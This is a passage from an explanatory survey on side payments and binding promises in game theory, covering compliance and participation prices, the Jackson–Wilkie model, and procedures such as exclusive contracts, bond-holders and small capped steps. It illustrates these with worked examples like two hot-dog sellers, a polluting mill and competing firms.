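Gupta and Schewe (2018) give a similar example. In equilibrium, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. The leader instead commits to an action under which he can get at most 1 without a payment, and she pays him 1 for a reply that earns her 10. She ends with 9 and he ends with 1. She could have paid him 2 and still kept 8, but the rules don't require it.

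The two prices can also differ in the weaker player's favour. In Gupta and Schewe's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation leaves him 7 better off than mutual defection, even without a payment. The stronger player still has to pay him 1, because he would do even better by defecting while the stronger player cooperates.

| Game | What the payer does | Compliance price | Participation price | Weaker player's payoff, before and after |
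|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog sellers | Stays at the beach | 10 | 10 | 50, then 50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Liu and colleagues) | Still defects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2, then 0.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Gupta and Schewe) | Switches to cooperating | 1 | None needed | −8, then 0 |
| Carol and Dan | Switches to B | 1 | 3 | 0, then −2 |
| Top and Bottom | Starts playing Top a third of the time | 2/3 on average | 2 | 2, then 2/3 |

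The two prices are equal when the payer keeps doing what she did in equilibrium, because the weaker player's alternatives then stay the same. If her new action makes his alternatives worse, the compliance price is the lower of the two and he loses from the deal. An offer that comes with a change in the payer's behaviour that would hurt him if he refused is a warning sign.

If Dan could restore the original game by saying no, Carol would have to pay the larger of the two prices, which is 3. She would keep 7 and still want the switch. A right of refusal protects the weaker player, but it doesn't guarantee the best total. In the prisoner's dilemma from Liu and colleagues, the payer already pays the participation price, and she still prefers to defect. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* proposes to protect players like Dan by having them make promises in small steps.

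### When the cheapest offer is also the best for both together

The payer picks the efficient outcome whenever her action does not affect M(x), the most the weaker player can get without her money. Her payoff is then the total minus a constant, so maximising it also maximises the total.

Jackson and Wilkie study a case where this holds, the one-sided externality, in which one player's actions affect the other but not the reverse. A steel mill pollutes the air around a laundry. The mill's output affects the laundry's profit, and nothing the laundry does affects the mill. Suppose the mill can choose between three levels of output, and the laundry always makes the best of whatever the mill does:

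| Mill's output | Mill's profit | Laundry's profit | Total | Payment needed | Laundry keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 120 | 0 | 20 |
| Medium | 90 | 60 | **150** | 10 | **50** |
| Low | 50 | 80 | 130 | 50 | 30 |

The mill can always earn 100 by ignoring the laundry, so the laundry has to make up any shortfall below 100. The laundry does best by paying the mill 10 for medium output, which is also the efficient choice. Paying for low output would earn the laundry another 20 but require it to pay another 40. The laundry can't make the mill's alternatives worse, so the compliance price and the participation price are the same, and the mill ends up with 100.

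Jackson and Wilkie find that this outcome remains an equilibrium even if the mill can make promises too. Given the laundry's offer, the mill already gets as much as it would by polluting freely, and any promise of its own would only increase what it pays. They extend the result to the simplest kind of employment, where only the worker acts and the employer pays for those actions. This result requires that the employer can see the worker's actions and knows what they cost.

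## Check what happens when the weaker player can make offers too

Alice's $10 offer to Bob works only if he makes no promises of his own. But he would rather pay her to go to the airport than accept her $10. Both sellers want to be the one who pays, but only one can be. Jackson and Wilkie studied games in which both players can make promises and found that this often prevents the efficient deal. The usual explanations for failed bargains don't apply, because nobody hides information, contracts cost nothing to write, and a court enforces every promise.

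### Promises first, then actions

Their model has two stages. In the first, both players announce their promises at the same moment. A promise sets a payment to the other player for every cell of the payoff table. It has no upper limit, and it can depend on the promiser's own action as well as the other player's. Players can only promise to give money, so threats of theft or violence are outside the model. In the second stage, both players have heard all the promises, and each chooses an action. If the outcome is x, player i ends up with

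Uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is her payoff in the base game, tⱼᵢ(x) is what the other player promised her for that outcome, and tᵢⱼ(x) is what she promised him.

Jackson and Wilkie look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which the players' actions must be in equilibrium after any set of promises, including unexpected ones, and neither player can gain by announcing different promises at the start. An outcome, which includes both the actions and the final payoffs, is "supportable" if such an equilibrium leads to it without either player choosing promises or actions at random along the way.

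A player has no formal right to refuse a promise, but he can cancel it. If Alice promises Bob $11 for a particular outcome, Bob can promise her $11 for the same outcome, and the two payments net to zero. The main results for two players depend on this move.

### What each player could get alone

A player's solo payoff is what she can secure if she alone may promise payments. Her promises may lead to several equilibria, so Jackson and Wilkie assume the worst of them for her:

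uᵢˢ = sup over tᵢ of [min over μ in NE(tᵢ) of Uᵢ(μ, tᵢ)].

NE(tᵢ) is the set of equilibria that can follow her promises tᵢ when the other player promises nothing. She picks the promises that make her lowest payoff among those equilibria as high as possible. The formula uses "sup", the least upper bound, because she may be able to get arbitrarily close to the best amount without reaching it, as with Alice's $190 if Bob breaks ties against her.

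Alice's solo payoff is therefore 190. To find Bob's, suppose he promises her $21 if she goes to the airport while he sells at the beach:

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | 100, **50** | **200**, 40 |
| Alice: airport | **101**, **79** | 40, 20 |

The beach is still Bob's dominant strategy. Alice can see that he will be there, and she prefers $101 at the airport to $100 beside him. As Bob shrinks the extra dollar toward zero, his payoff rises toward $80. He can't get more than that, because while he is at the beach, Alice can always make $100 there too, and the two of them earn at most $180 together. If he went to the airport, she could make $200, which would leave him with at most $40.

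### Why no deal between the sellers holds

Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome is supportable only if each player ends up with at least their solo payoff. If Bob expected to get less than 80, he could do better by changing his promises. In equilibrium, he knows what Alice will promise, so he can cancel her promises by promising the same sums back to her in each outcome. He can then add the promise he would make if he were the only one who could make promises. The sellers now face the same payoffs as if Alice had promised nothing, so Bob gets within a penny of 80. Alice can respond in the same way to any plan that would give her less than 190.

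The two solo payoffs add up to 270, and the sellers can earn at most 240 together. No outcome is supportable.

Suppose Alice promises Bob $11 to go to the airport while she sells at the beach, and Bob promises nothing. He would end up with $51. He can do better by promising her $21 to swap places and also promising to hand back her $11. The only equilibrium is then the one in the table above, where he gets $79. If he left her $11 promise standing, there would be a second equilibrium, and they might end up there, with Bob going to the airport for $51.

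Alice could prevent this by raising her offer to $40, since Bob would then make $80 at the airport. But as long as Bob promises nothing, she has no reason to pay much more than $10. No payment is stable, because it would have to be both at least $40 and at most $10.

Both sellers would still accept any price from $10 to $100. But at every such price, at least one seller would do better by announcing something else.

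If the game has an equilibrium, at least one seller must choose promises at random. The cancelling argument doesn't rule that out, because Bob can't return a promise exactly when he doesn't know which one Alice will make. Jackson and Wilkie report that random promises would not restore efficiency in many of their examples, but they aren't sure whether this is always true. The cancelling argument also depends on having only two players, since with three or more it can cost too much to cancel someone's promises.

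The ability to cancel protects a weaker player from some offers. With Carol and Dan, Carol's promises left Dan about 2 worse off than if she had made none. If Dan can make promises too, he can return hers and stay at his solo payoff of 0. But Carol's solo payoff is 9 and their best combined payoff is 7, so they have no stable deal either.

### How promises can ruin a good equilibrium

Promises can also do damage in a game that had no problem without them. Jackson and Wilkie prove that a Nash equilibrium of the base game survives, with the same payoffs, exactly when it gives each player at least their solo payoff. If it gives a player less, that player will cancel the other's promises and add their own. If it gives both players enough, they can promise nothing, because a player who does make a promise should expect the worst equilibrium that follows from it, which is worth no more to them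 than their solo payoff.

In the earlier game where two players each choose A or B, this works well. The solo payoffs are 2 each, so the good equilibrium survives and the bad one doesn't. In another of their games, the good equilibrium is lost:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Top and Left is an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, split equally. But the row player can promise the column player a large sum if she plays anything except Middle, plus a penny if he plays Centre. She will then play Middle, and he will play Centre for the penny, which leaves her with almost 3. The column player can do the same by committing himself to Right and offering her a penny to play Bottom. The two solo payoffs are 3 each, which together exceed the best total of 4, so no outcome is supportable.

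A player can sometimes gain by promising to pay the other player if she herself takes a particular action. One of Jackson and Wilkie's games has an equilibrium worth 1 to the row player and 10 to the column player. If the row player promises to pay him 2 whenever she plays her part in that equilibrium, she has a reason not to play it. The two then play a guessing game in which both choose at random, and her average payoff rises to 1.5 while his falls to 5.

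*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* has a smaller example based on Chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight for each other:

| | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row: swerve | 0, 0 | **1**, **2** |
| Row: straight | **2**, **0** | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. The row player can prevent this outcome by promising to pay the column player 20 if it happens. The promise lowers her own payoff from that outcome to −19, so going straight becomes her dominant strategy, and the column player has to swerve. She gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while the total drops from 3 to 2.

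The column player can make a matching move, so this doesn't settle the outcome in her favour. He can return her 20 and promise 20 of his own if he swerves while she goes straight. Each player's solo payoff is 2, and these add up to 4, more than the best total of 3.

### When promises on both sides support cooperation

Having enough total welfare to cover both solo payoffs doesn't guarantee a deal, because the promises that hold an outcome in place can give the other player a new opportunity. Jackson and Wilkie therefore work out the smallest promises that any equilibrium with actions x and payoffs u must contain. For each outcome x̂ in which the other player does his part of x, player i promises

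tᵢⱼ(x̂) = max[vᵢ(x̂) − uᵢ, 0],

and for all other outcomes she promises nothing. In other words, she hands over anything she earns above her agreed payoff uᵢ. This pays the other player his share and removes her own gain from cheating.

In the following game, the efficient outcome is Top and Left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Bottom | 5, 0 | 0, 6 |

The column player can always get 6 by playing Right, so the row player has to pay him 2 for Top and Left. That leaves her with 2, and she would gain by switching to Bottom, where she gets 5. To rule this out, she also has to promise him 3 for Bottom and Left. These promises work when the column player's payoff at Bottom and Left is 0. If it were 4, the promise of 3 would raise it to 7, and he could pay her a penny to play Bottom and keep almost 7, which is more than his solo payoff of 6.

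The full test replaces the solo payoff with a modified one, the payoff a player can secure by choosing her own promises after the other player has made his smallest ones. An outcome is supportable exactly when each player gets at least their own modified payoff.

The two-person charity game fails even the simpler test. Each person gets 2 if both give and nothing if neither does. If only one gives, the giver gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises the other 2 for giving, both giving becomes an equilibrium, an idea that Jackson and Wilkie trace to Guttman's 1978 work on matching donations. But these promises are not best replies to each other. While he promises her 2 for giving, she can promise him slightly more than 1 for every unit that either of them gives. She then gives nothing, he gives, and she gets nearly 3 instead of 2. Guttman's result avoids this because his donors can match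 only the other person's gifts. Jackson and Wilkie point out that in practice donors often offer to match any gift.

A small change in the payoffs reverses the answer. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The solo payoffs are again 3 each, but the best total is now 6. If each player promises to pay the other 1 after defecting alone, neither gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is supportable.

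In any symmetric prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, the full test reduces to comparing two gains from defecting. Mutual cooperation is supportable exactly when a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Lone defector, lone cooperator | Both defect | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | Cooperation supportable? |
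|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | 2 each | 4, −1 | 0 each | 2 | 1 | No |
| Charity game with changed payoffs | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6 each | 1, 0 | 0.2 each | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| Gupta and Schewe | −1 each | 0, −10 | −8 each | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* | 0 each | 1, −2 | −1 each | 1 | 1 | Yes |

This condition is easier to meet than the one for a single payer, who commits to cooperating only if the first gain is at most half the second. Letting the weaker player make offers can therefore help as well as hurt. In the charity game with changed payoffs, a single payer would defect and buy the other player's cooperation for 1, which gives a total of 4. If both players can promise payments, they can reach a total of 6.

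### Shared goods and competing firms

The polluting mill and the laundry, where only one side's actions affect the other, pass the test because their solo payoffs of 100 and 50 add up to the best total.

When both players' actions matter, the one with the smaller stake can still spoil the deal. Jackson and Wilkie give an example in which two people contribute to a public good that one values more than the other. Suppose two neighbours pay for a shared garden. If their contributions add up to X, the first neighbour gets 1.6√X and the second gets 0.4√X, minus what each contributed. Without promises, the first contributes 0.64 and the second nothing, which leaves them with payoffs of 0.64 and 0.32. The efficient amount is X = 1, which would raise their combined payoff from 0.96 to 1.

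If the first neighbour offered the second 0.8 for each unit he gives, he would pay for the whole garden and she would end up with 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. The second neighbour could pay her 0.04 to raise her own gift to 1. The extra 0.36 she gives brings her 0.32 in enjoyment, so he only has to cover the difference, and he would be left with 0.36. The solo payoffs are therefore at least 0.8 for her and 0.36 for him, which together exceed 1. She could get more than 0.8 with a better offer, but 0.8 is enough to rule out a stable deal.

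For competing firms, the effect of letting both make offers depends on how they compete. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 30 minus total output, and production is free. In equilibrium, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Together they could earn at most 225, by making 15 units in total. But either firm could commit to making 18 units by promising to pay its rival a huge sum if it breaks that commitment. The rival could then earn at most 36, so the first firm can pay it 36 to shut down. The first firm sells its 18 units at a price of 12 and keeps 216 − 36 = 180. Either firm could do this, but they can't both earn 180, because that would total 360, more than the 225 available.

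In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. With the same demand, the equilibrium price and profits are zero. The most the firms could earn together is again 225, if both charge 15 and share the market. A firm that undercut this price by a penny would take almost all of the 225. To prevent that, each firm promises to pay its rival half of the 225 if it undercuts. Jackson and Wilkie show that each firm's modified solo payoff is then exactly half of the 225, so this outcome is supportable.

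The two cases differ because a Cournot firm can flood the market, which leaves its rival with little to lose by shutting down, so a small payment is enough to buy it off. A Bertrand firm can't do this because its rival can undercut any profitable price. In both cases, "efficient" refers only to the firms' profits, and their customers would be better off if the deal failed.

### Payments between learning programs

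In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study people who let software play for them, as many online advertisers do. Each user sets a payment policy once, and the programs then play the same game many times. The programs are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run their average payoff is at least as high as the best single action in hindsight would have given them. They respond to the payoffs they receive, including the payments, and don't reason about promises.

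In the paper's opening example, a prisoner's dilemma, both programs learn to defect and each user averages 1/3. If the first user's program pays the second user's slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the second program learns to cooperate while the first keeps defecting. The first user then averages just under 5/3 and the second just over 1/3.

The second user might respond by paying the first user's program to cooperate. To block this, the first user has her program pay the maximum amount whenever it cooperates. This works because the model caps payments, so the second user can return the maximum payment but can't add to it. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a player can always do both. Neither user can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy.

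The arrangement is also stable with the roles reversed, but the users' combined payoff then averages 1 instead of 2 because the game's payoffs are asymmetric. The model doesn't determine which user pays.

The cancelling argument still guarantees each user a minimum payoff, though it is lower than the solo payoff. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that no equilibrium between two users leaves either worse off than if nobody paid, because a user who was worse off could return every payment and restore the original game. They also prove that in a broad class of two-player games, at least one user gains by starting to pay, so the users won't keep to an arrangement without payments.

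They also show which player would want to pay for the efficient outcome. The increase in total welfare over the outcome without payments must be larger than the amount the other player could gain, compared with his current payoff, by best responding to the payer's new action. For the sellers, the increase is $90. Alice stays at the beach, where Bob's best reply earns him the same $50 as before, so she gains by paying. Bob would have to move to the airport, where Alice's best reply earns her $200, or $100 more than before. This is more than the $90 increase, so Bob would not gain by paying.

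### Does the order of the offers matter?

Jackson and Wilkie argue that it is largely unimportant whether the players announce their promises at once or in turn, though Bob might just take Alice's offer if he heard it first. As long as each player can respond to the other's latest promise, they can stop only where both get at least their solo payoffs. If one player can't respond, Jackson and Wilkie argue, the outcome would still be inefficient, though in a different way. Any losses from waiting or writing contracts would also count as inefficiency.

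The claim about a player who can't respond is too strong. Suppose Alice announces her promises, then Bob announces his, and neither can change them afterwards. Alice knows that Bob can secure $80 by cancelling her promises and adding his own, so she offers him slightly more than $40 to go to the airport. He can't improve on that, and she keeps almost $160. If Bob announces first, Alice can secure $190, so he promises nothing and she pays him slightly more than $10. The outcome is efficient in either order, but each seller does better by announcing second.

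Yamada (2005), in *Alternate contracts for side payments*, studied two players who take turns making binding offers. He found that taking turns allows more efficiency, of a certain type, than making offers simultaneously.

Efficiency is even easier to reach when the players also take turns acting. Dutta and Siconolfi (2019), in *Asynchronous games with transfers*, study such games, where players can promise payments one period ahead. If the game has a fixed end, its only equilibrium has the highest total welfare. Dutta and Siconolfi (2017), in *A Welfare Theorem for Asynchronous Games with Transfers*, prove a similar result for games without an end, where other equilibria can arise only if the players' strategies depend on an unlimited history of past payments.

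None of this helps Alice and Bob if they choose their locations at the same time and can both keep changing their promises until they leave in the morning. Each can then respond to any offer the other makes. To keep a deal in place, they need a rule about who can promise what, and when.

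## Choose a procedure that keeps the deal from being undone

Bob can undo Alice's offer by returning her money and, at the same time, paying her to swap places. Several procedures either rule out one of these moves or make it too expensive. They differ in what they require of the players and in which deals they protect.

### Pay only for the other player's action

The simplest remedy is to limit what players can promise, as Guttman did with matching donations. The economist Hal Varian's 1994 compensation mechanism similarly lets each player offer to pay the other for cooperating and promise nothing else.

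Under a rule like this, each seller can only offer to pay the other for going to the airport. Suppose Alice offers Bob $10. Bob can still offer her $21 to go in his place, but he can no longer give back her $10. With both offers in place, there is one equilibrium where Bob goes to the airport and another where Alice does. If they both expect Bob to go, he gains nothing from his offer, and Alice's deal holds.

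The rule allows this deal but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Alice has offered Bob $15, and Bob pays her $42 to go to the airport. She ends with $122 and he ends with $58. If he cut his payment, they might switch to the other equilibrium, where he would get only $55. Alice could pay Bob enough to make the airport better for him whatever she did, but that would cost her more than $80 and leave her with less than $120. Neither has a reason to change their offer, so the total stays at $180 instead of $240.

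*Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) shows that such rewards can lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when two conditions hold. First, mutual cooperation must have the highest total payoff. Second, either both players must gain at least as much by defecting against a cooperator as against a defector, or both must gain at most as much.

Every symmetric prisoner's dilemma meets the second condition, including the charity game. If the players can only reward each other for giving, the mutual promises of 2, which failed before, are stable. If she withdraws her promise, he will keep his money whatever she does. She will still give, to collect his 2, but she will end with 1 instead of 2. If she can also offer to pay him when she herself gives, she can break the deal in the way Jackson and Wilkie describe.

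Rewards can fail if the players' temptations differ, as in this game:

| | Second player: cooperate | Second player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| First player: cooperate | 2, 2 | −3, 4 |
| First player: defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by defecting against a defector. For the second player, the gains are 2 and 1. To support cooperation, the first player would have to pay the second 2, and he would pay her no more than 1, so she would end with 1. She can end with 1.5 instead by cutting her offer to 1.5 and defecting. He will still cooperate, because 1.5 is more than the 1 he loses by cooperating against a defector.

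### Penalties instead of rewards

Qin also studied penalties, where a player promises to pay the other if she defects while he cooperates. In the game above, cooperation is an equilibrium if the first player promises a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 2. If either promises less, both defect, and the player who promised less ends with 0 instead of 2. These penalties are also the smallest promises in Jackson and Wilkie's test for two players. The game passes that test, so the deal holds even if the players can promise anything. In some other games only rewards work, and in others neither rewards nor penalties do.

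A penalty for defecting can be too large to support cooperation. In Qin's numerical example, any penalties between 2 and 9 work. The lower limit is what a player gains by defecting alone, and the upper limit is the harm that defection does to the other player. If one player had to pay more than 9 for defecting, the other would rather be cheated than have both cooperate. He could then offer too small a penalty for his own defection, expect her to defect in response, and collect her payment. Common-law courts refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual harm, but larger penalties wouldn't help these players anyway.

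*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) avoids the upper limit by making the defector lose something that nobody else receives. In the paper's example, two suspects each serve one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Confessing saves at most five years, so staying silent becomes each suspect's dominant strategy, and each serves one year.

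If the contract takes effect only when both players sign, signing can't hurt either one. They don't need to bargain over the size of the penalty, because it only has to exceed the most that a player could gain by defecting. Fligler extends the contract to a class of prisoner's dilemmas with many players. There, no group can gain by breaking the deal together, even if its members can pay each other.

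Nobody pays a penalty when everyone cooperates, so penalties don't change the payoffs from cooperation and can't compensate someone who loses from the deal. For example, Bob would refuse a contract that only penalised him for going to the beach.

### Put everything in one contract

A player may hesitate to make the first offer because the other might not return the favour. Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, study players who exchange offers in turn, and they give this example:

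| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Row: defect | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

The row player would have to pay the column player more than 3 to make cooperation his dominant strategy. She would then defect and keep less than 2, which is worse than the 3 she gets without a deal. The column player is in the same position, so neither makes an offer.

The row player can solve this by promising the column player 3 for cooperating, on the condition that he promises her the same. If he refuses, neither owes anything. If he accepts and both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 4. A player who defected alone would get only 2, so neither gains by defecting. If mutual defection gave each player only 1, they wouldn't need the condition. Her offer of 2 would raise the payoffs to 3 for her and 2 for him, and his offer of 2 in return would raise both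 to 4.

A conditional offer protects a player from paying alone, but it doesn't stop Bob from making another promise after he accepts Alice's. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that rules out any other contract between the same people. If Alice offers $30 on these terms and Bob signs, he gets $70 and can't hand the money back or pay her to swap.

Whether he signs depends on what happens if he refuses. If neither seller can make promises after a refusal, he would earn $50, so he accepts the $70. If both can still make promises, he has to compare the $70 with what he expects to earn when they do. The sellers have no stable deal in that case, so he may well hold out for more.

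Jackson and Wilkie also describe a contract that needs no such clause. The players agree to divide their combined earnings in fixed proportions, whatever each does. If Alice takes two-thirds and Bob one-third, both want the highest total. Alice then gets $160 and Bob $80, and no further promise could improve on that for either of them.

Players may not need to pool everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of their own earnings that players can keep while making cooperation a dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma from Liu and colleagues, where mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and defecting alone pays 1, each player can keep 60% of their earnings and must give 40% to the other player. This contract depends only on earnings, so nobody has to check what the players did.

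### Let either player void the promises

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* considers a stronger right of refusal. After the players make their promises, each votes on whether to keep them, and a single "no" vote restores the base game.

This protects Dan, whose workshop would lose from a switch to standard B. Carol's cheapest offer left him with −1.9, so he would vote against it and both would stay with standard A. She could instead promise him 6 if both switch. That would divide their best total of 7 into 4 for her and 3 for him, and both would vote to keep the promise. Both plan to vote against any other offer. A plan like this can support any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than in some equilibrium of the base game.

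But the threat behind such plans is weak. Suppose Alice and Bob have planned a payment of $30, but Bob cancels it and makes his earlier offer of $21 to swap places. Both would do better under his promises than in the base game, yet the plan requires both to vote against them. Voting against is a best reply only because one vote against is enough to reject the promises, so neither player can change the outcome by voting for them alone.

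If the sellers voted for what they preferred, Bob's counter-offer would stand. Alice could break a deal in the same way by offering him slightly more than $10. The right to void promises would then stop offers that leave someone worse off, but it wouldn't determine who pays whom. It also requires players to be able to cancel each other's binding contracts, which is unrealistic according to the paper.

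### Commit in small steps

The paper's alternative is to let players make their promises gradually. In each round, a player can promise to pay another player or burn money, up to a fixed cap for each outcome. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to hold another round. One vote to stop ends the rounds, and the players then choose their actions with all the promises so far in force.

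Suppose the cap is 1 and Carol and Dan again aim for 4 and 3. In each of six rounds, Carol promises Dan 1 more if both switch to B:

| Rounds completed | Carol's payoff if both switch | Dan's payoff if both switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

They then end the rounds and both choose B. If either departs from the plan before then, they stop at once and both choose A, which gives them nothing. This outcome is a punishment equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium that leaves each player with less than the plan would.

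The cap keeps the punishment available. When both use A, a player who switches alone loses 2, and a single promise of 1 can't make up for that. Earlier, Carol could get Dan to switch by promising him 2.1, but she can no longer promise that much in one round. If she tried to build up to it, Dan would end the rounds after her first step.

The punishment is less convincing because it hurts both players. If Carol stopped after the fourth round, switching would give her 6 and Dan 1, which would already be an equilibrium. She continues only if she believes Dan would choose A and get nothing rather than take the 1.

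Alice and Bob need some preparation before they can use this method. If she simply raised her offer round by round, Bob would prefer the airport once it passed $10. That would be the only equilibrium, so she could stop there without any punishment. They have to create a punishment first. With a cap of $5 and a planned payment of $30, the following sequence works:

1. Over ten rounds, Bob promises to burn $50 if he is at the beach while Alice is at the airport.
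2. Over eight rounds, Alice promises to burn $40 if both are at the beach.
3. Over six rounds, Alice promises Bob $30 if he goes to the airport while she stays at the beach.

They end up with this table:

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | 60, 50 | **170**, **70** |
| Alice: airport | **80**, **50** | 40, 20 |

The planned outcome is now an equilibrium, and nobody burns any money in it. Alice at the airport and Bob at the beach is also an equilibrium, and it is the punishment if anyone breaks off during the third step. In the first two steps, the beach is still Bob's dominant strategy, so breaking off leaves him with about $50 and Alice with about $100 at most. The cap also prevents Bob's old counter-offer, since he would need more than $20 at once to change Alice's choice.

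The paper proves that a suitable plan exists in any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium. An equilibrium is non-degenerate if players strictly prefer the actions they use to those they don't, and if small changes in the payoffs shift any mixing only slightly. Most equilibria meet this condition. Any division of the highest total payoff that gives every player more than that equilibrium does can be achieved with a small enough cap. When some outcome is better for everyone before any payment, promises to burn money are enough.

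This game is an exception:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Row: C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but each player would do equally well by switching to B. Both choosing C gives the highest total payoff. However small the cap is, the row player can promise to burn a little if both choose A, and to pay the column player a little if he chooses B while she chooses A. These promises make both choosing B the only equilibrium. The row player then ends the rounds and gets at least 9, more than she could expect from a deal on C, while the column player gets about 2 instead of 5.

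The method has practical limits too. Smaller caps require more rounds, and the proof gives no convenient way to calculate how small the cap must be. The players also need to know each other's payoffs and agree in advance how to divide the gain, for which the paper suggests a default such as an equal split. The paper leaves open whether the method can work when players have private information.

### Bring in a third person

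With two players, Bob can cancel Alice's promises because he is the only person she makes them to. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the base game can still be supported when players can promise side payments. A player can commit to an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if she does anything else. To release her, one of them would have to cover what she owes everyone, but he would receive only his own share. Any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some such equilibrium is also supportable, because the players can use that equilibrium as their fallback.

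Two players can add a third person who has no move in the game and only holds a bond, much like an escrow agent. In the charity game, adding this person is enough to support an outcome where both players give.

Jackson and Wilkie's result for bond-holders requires that neither player loses from the efficient outcome before any payment, so it doesn't apply here, because Bob does lose. But the same device works for the sellers. Alice promises that if she leaves the beach, she will pay $1,000 to Bob and another $1,000 to a bond-holder. Bob would now have to pay Alice at least $2,020 to get her to go to the airport, and he would get only $1,000 of it back. She also promises him $10 if he goes to the airport himself. He can't do better than that, so the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, and Alice keeps the whole gain.

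The pledge must be believable, so Alice needs to have $2,000 or be able to raise it. The bond-holder also has to be independent of Bob, because the two of them together would receive the full $2,000 and could hand it all back to Alice. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a coalition of everyone except one player can always undo that player's promises.

### Pay people for keeping to a plan

Liu and colleagues start from a plan that gives each player a strategy. Players can promise each other money only for following the plan. In a "self-enforcing transfer equilibrium", the payments each player receives must cover what they could gain by departing from the plan, and no player pays more than they could lose if the players they pay departed from it.

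In their prisoner's dilemma, each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. That covers the other player's gain from defecting and is less than the 0.6 the promising player would lose if the other defected. The payments cancel out, so each player ends with 0.6. For the sellers, the range of possible payments is the same as before.

The limit depends only on the payer's own losses, so she doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs. Liu and colleagues use this to design programs that learn as they play. In each round, a program pays each neighbour the difference between what the program earned from their interaction and the least it could have earned if the neighbour had acted differently. This gives the neighbour a reason to consider the program's payoff as well as its own. In simulated games with 64 players, two standard learning algorithms reached higher total welfare with payments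 than without them.

The payments are less secure than their name suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that the arrangement is an equilibrium only if each player is treated as two agents, one who sets the payments and one who chooses the action. A real player can change both at once. In their counterexample from earlier, the second player ends with 0.2 after paying the first to cooperate. If he only withdraws the payment, she defects and he gets 0. If he only defects, he gets 0.15, but if he does both, he gets more than 0.2.

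The arrangement can also depend on threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. If Alice cut a promised $30 to $11, Bob would be supposed to go to the beach, although that would cost him $1. The mediated package described earlier prevents the double change, but it also relies on a threat that isn't credible.

### Which procedure to use

An exclusive contract is usually the simplest choice if a court will enforce it. If the players can't rule out later promises, they can pool their earnings or use a bond-holder. Making the deal in small steps suits players who can't trust each other with large promises but have time to negotiate.

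| Procedure | What it requires | Main weakness | Does it work for Alice and Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | A ban on other kinds of promise | A worse deal may also be stable | Yes, but Bob might end up paying Alice |
| Penalties only | Both players gain without a payment | Cannot compensate a player who loses | No |
| Exclusive contract | Both sign, and courts void later promises | A player may hold out for better terms | Yes |
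| Pooled earnings | Earnings that others can check | Both must agree on the shares | Yes |
| Right to void all promises | Power to cancel binding contracts | Players may keep promises that break the plan | Only if they would carry out the threat |
| Small capped steps | Known payoffs and many rounds | The punishment hurts both players | Yes, with preparation and a believable threat |
| Bond-holder | A large pledge and an independent third person | The third person may collude | Yes, for $10 |
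| Mediated package | Enforceable actions as well as payments | Relies on a harsh response to refusal | Yes |

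## Predict how the gain will be divided

An exclusive contract or a bond-holder can keep a deal in place, but the sellers still have to agree on a payment between $10 and $100, which will determine how they divide their $90 gain. Theories that predict a specific payment differ mainly in their assumptions about what would happen after a refusal.

### Who makes the last offer

If Alice can make one offer, which Bob can only accept or refuse, she offers $10 and keeps the whole gain. If Bob makes the only offer, he asks for $100 and gets the whole gain.

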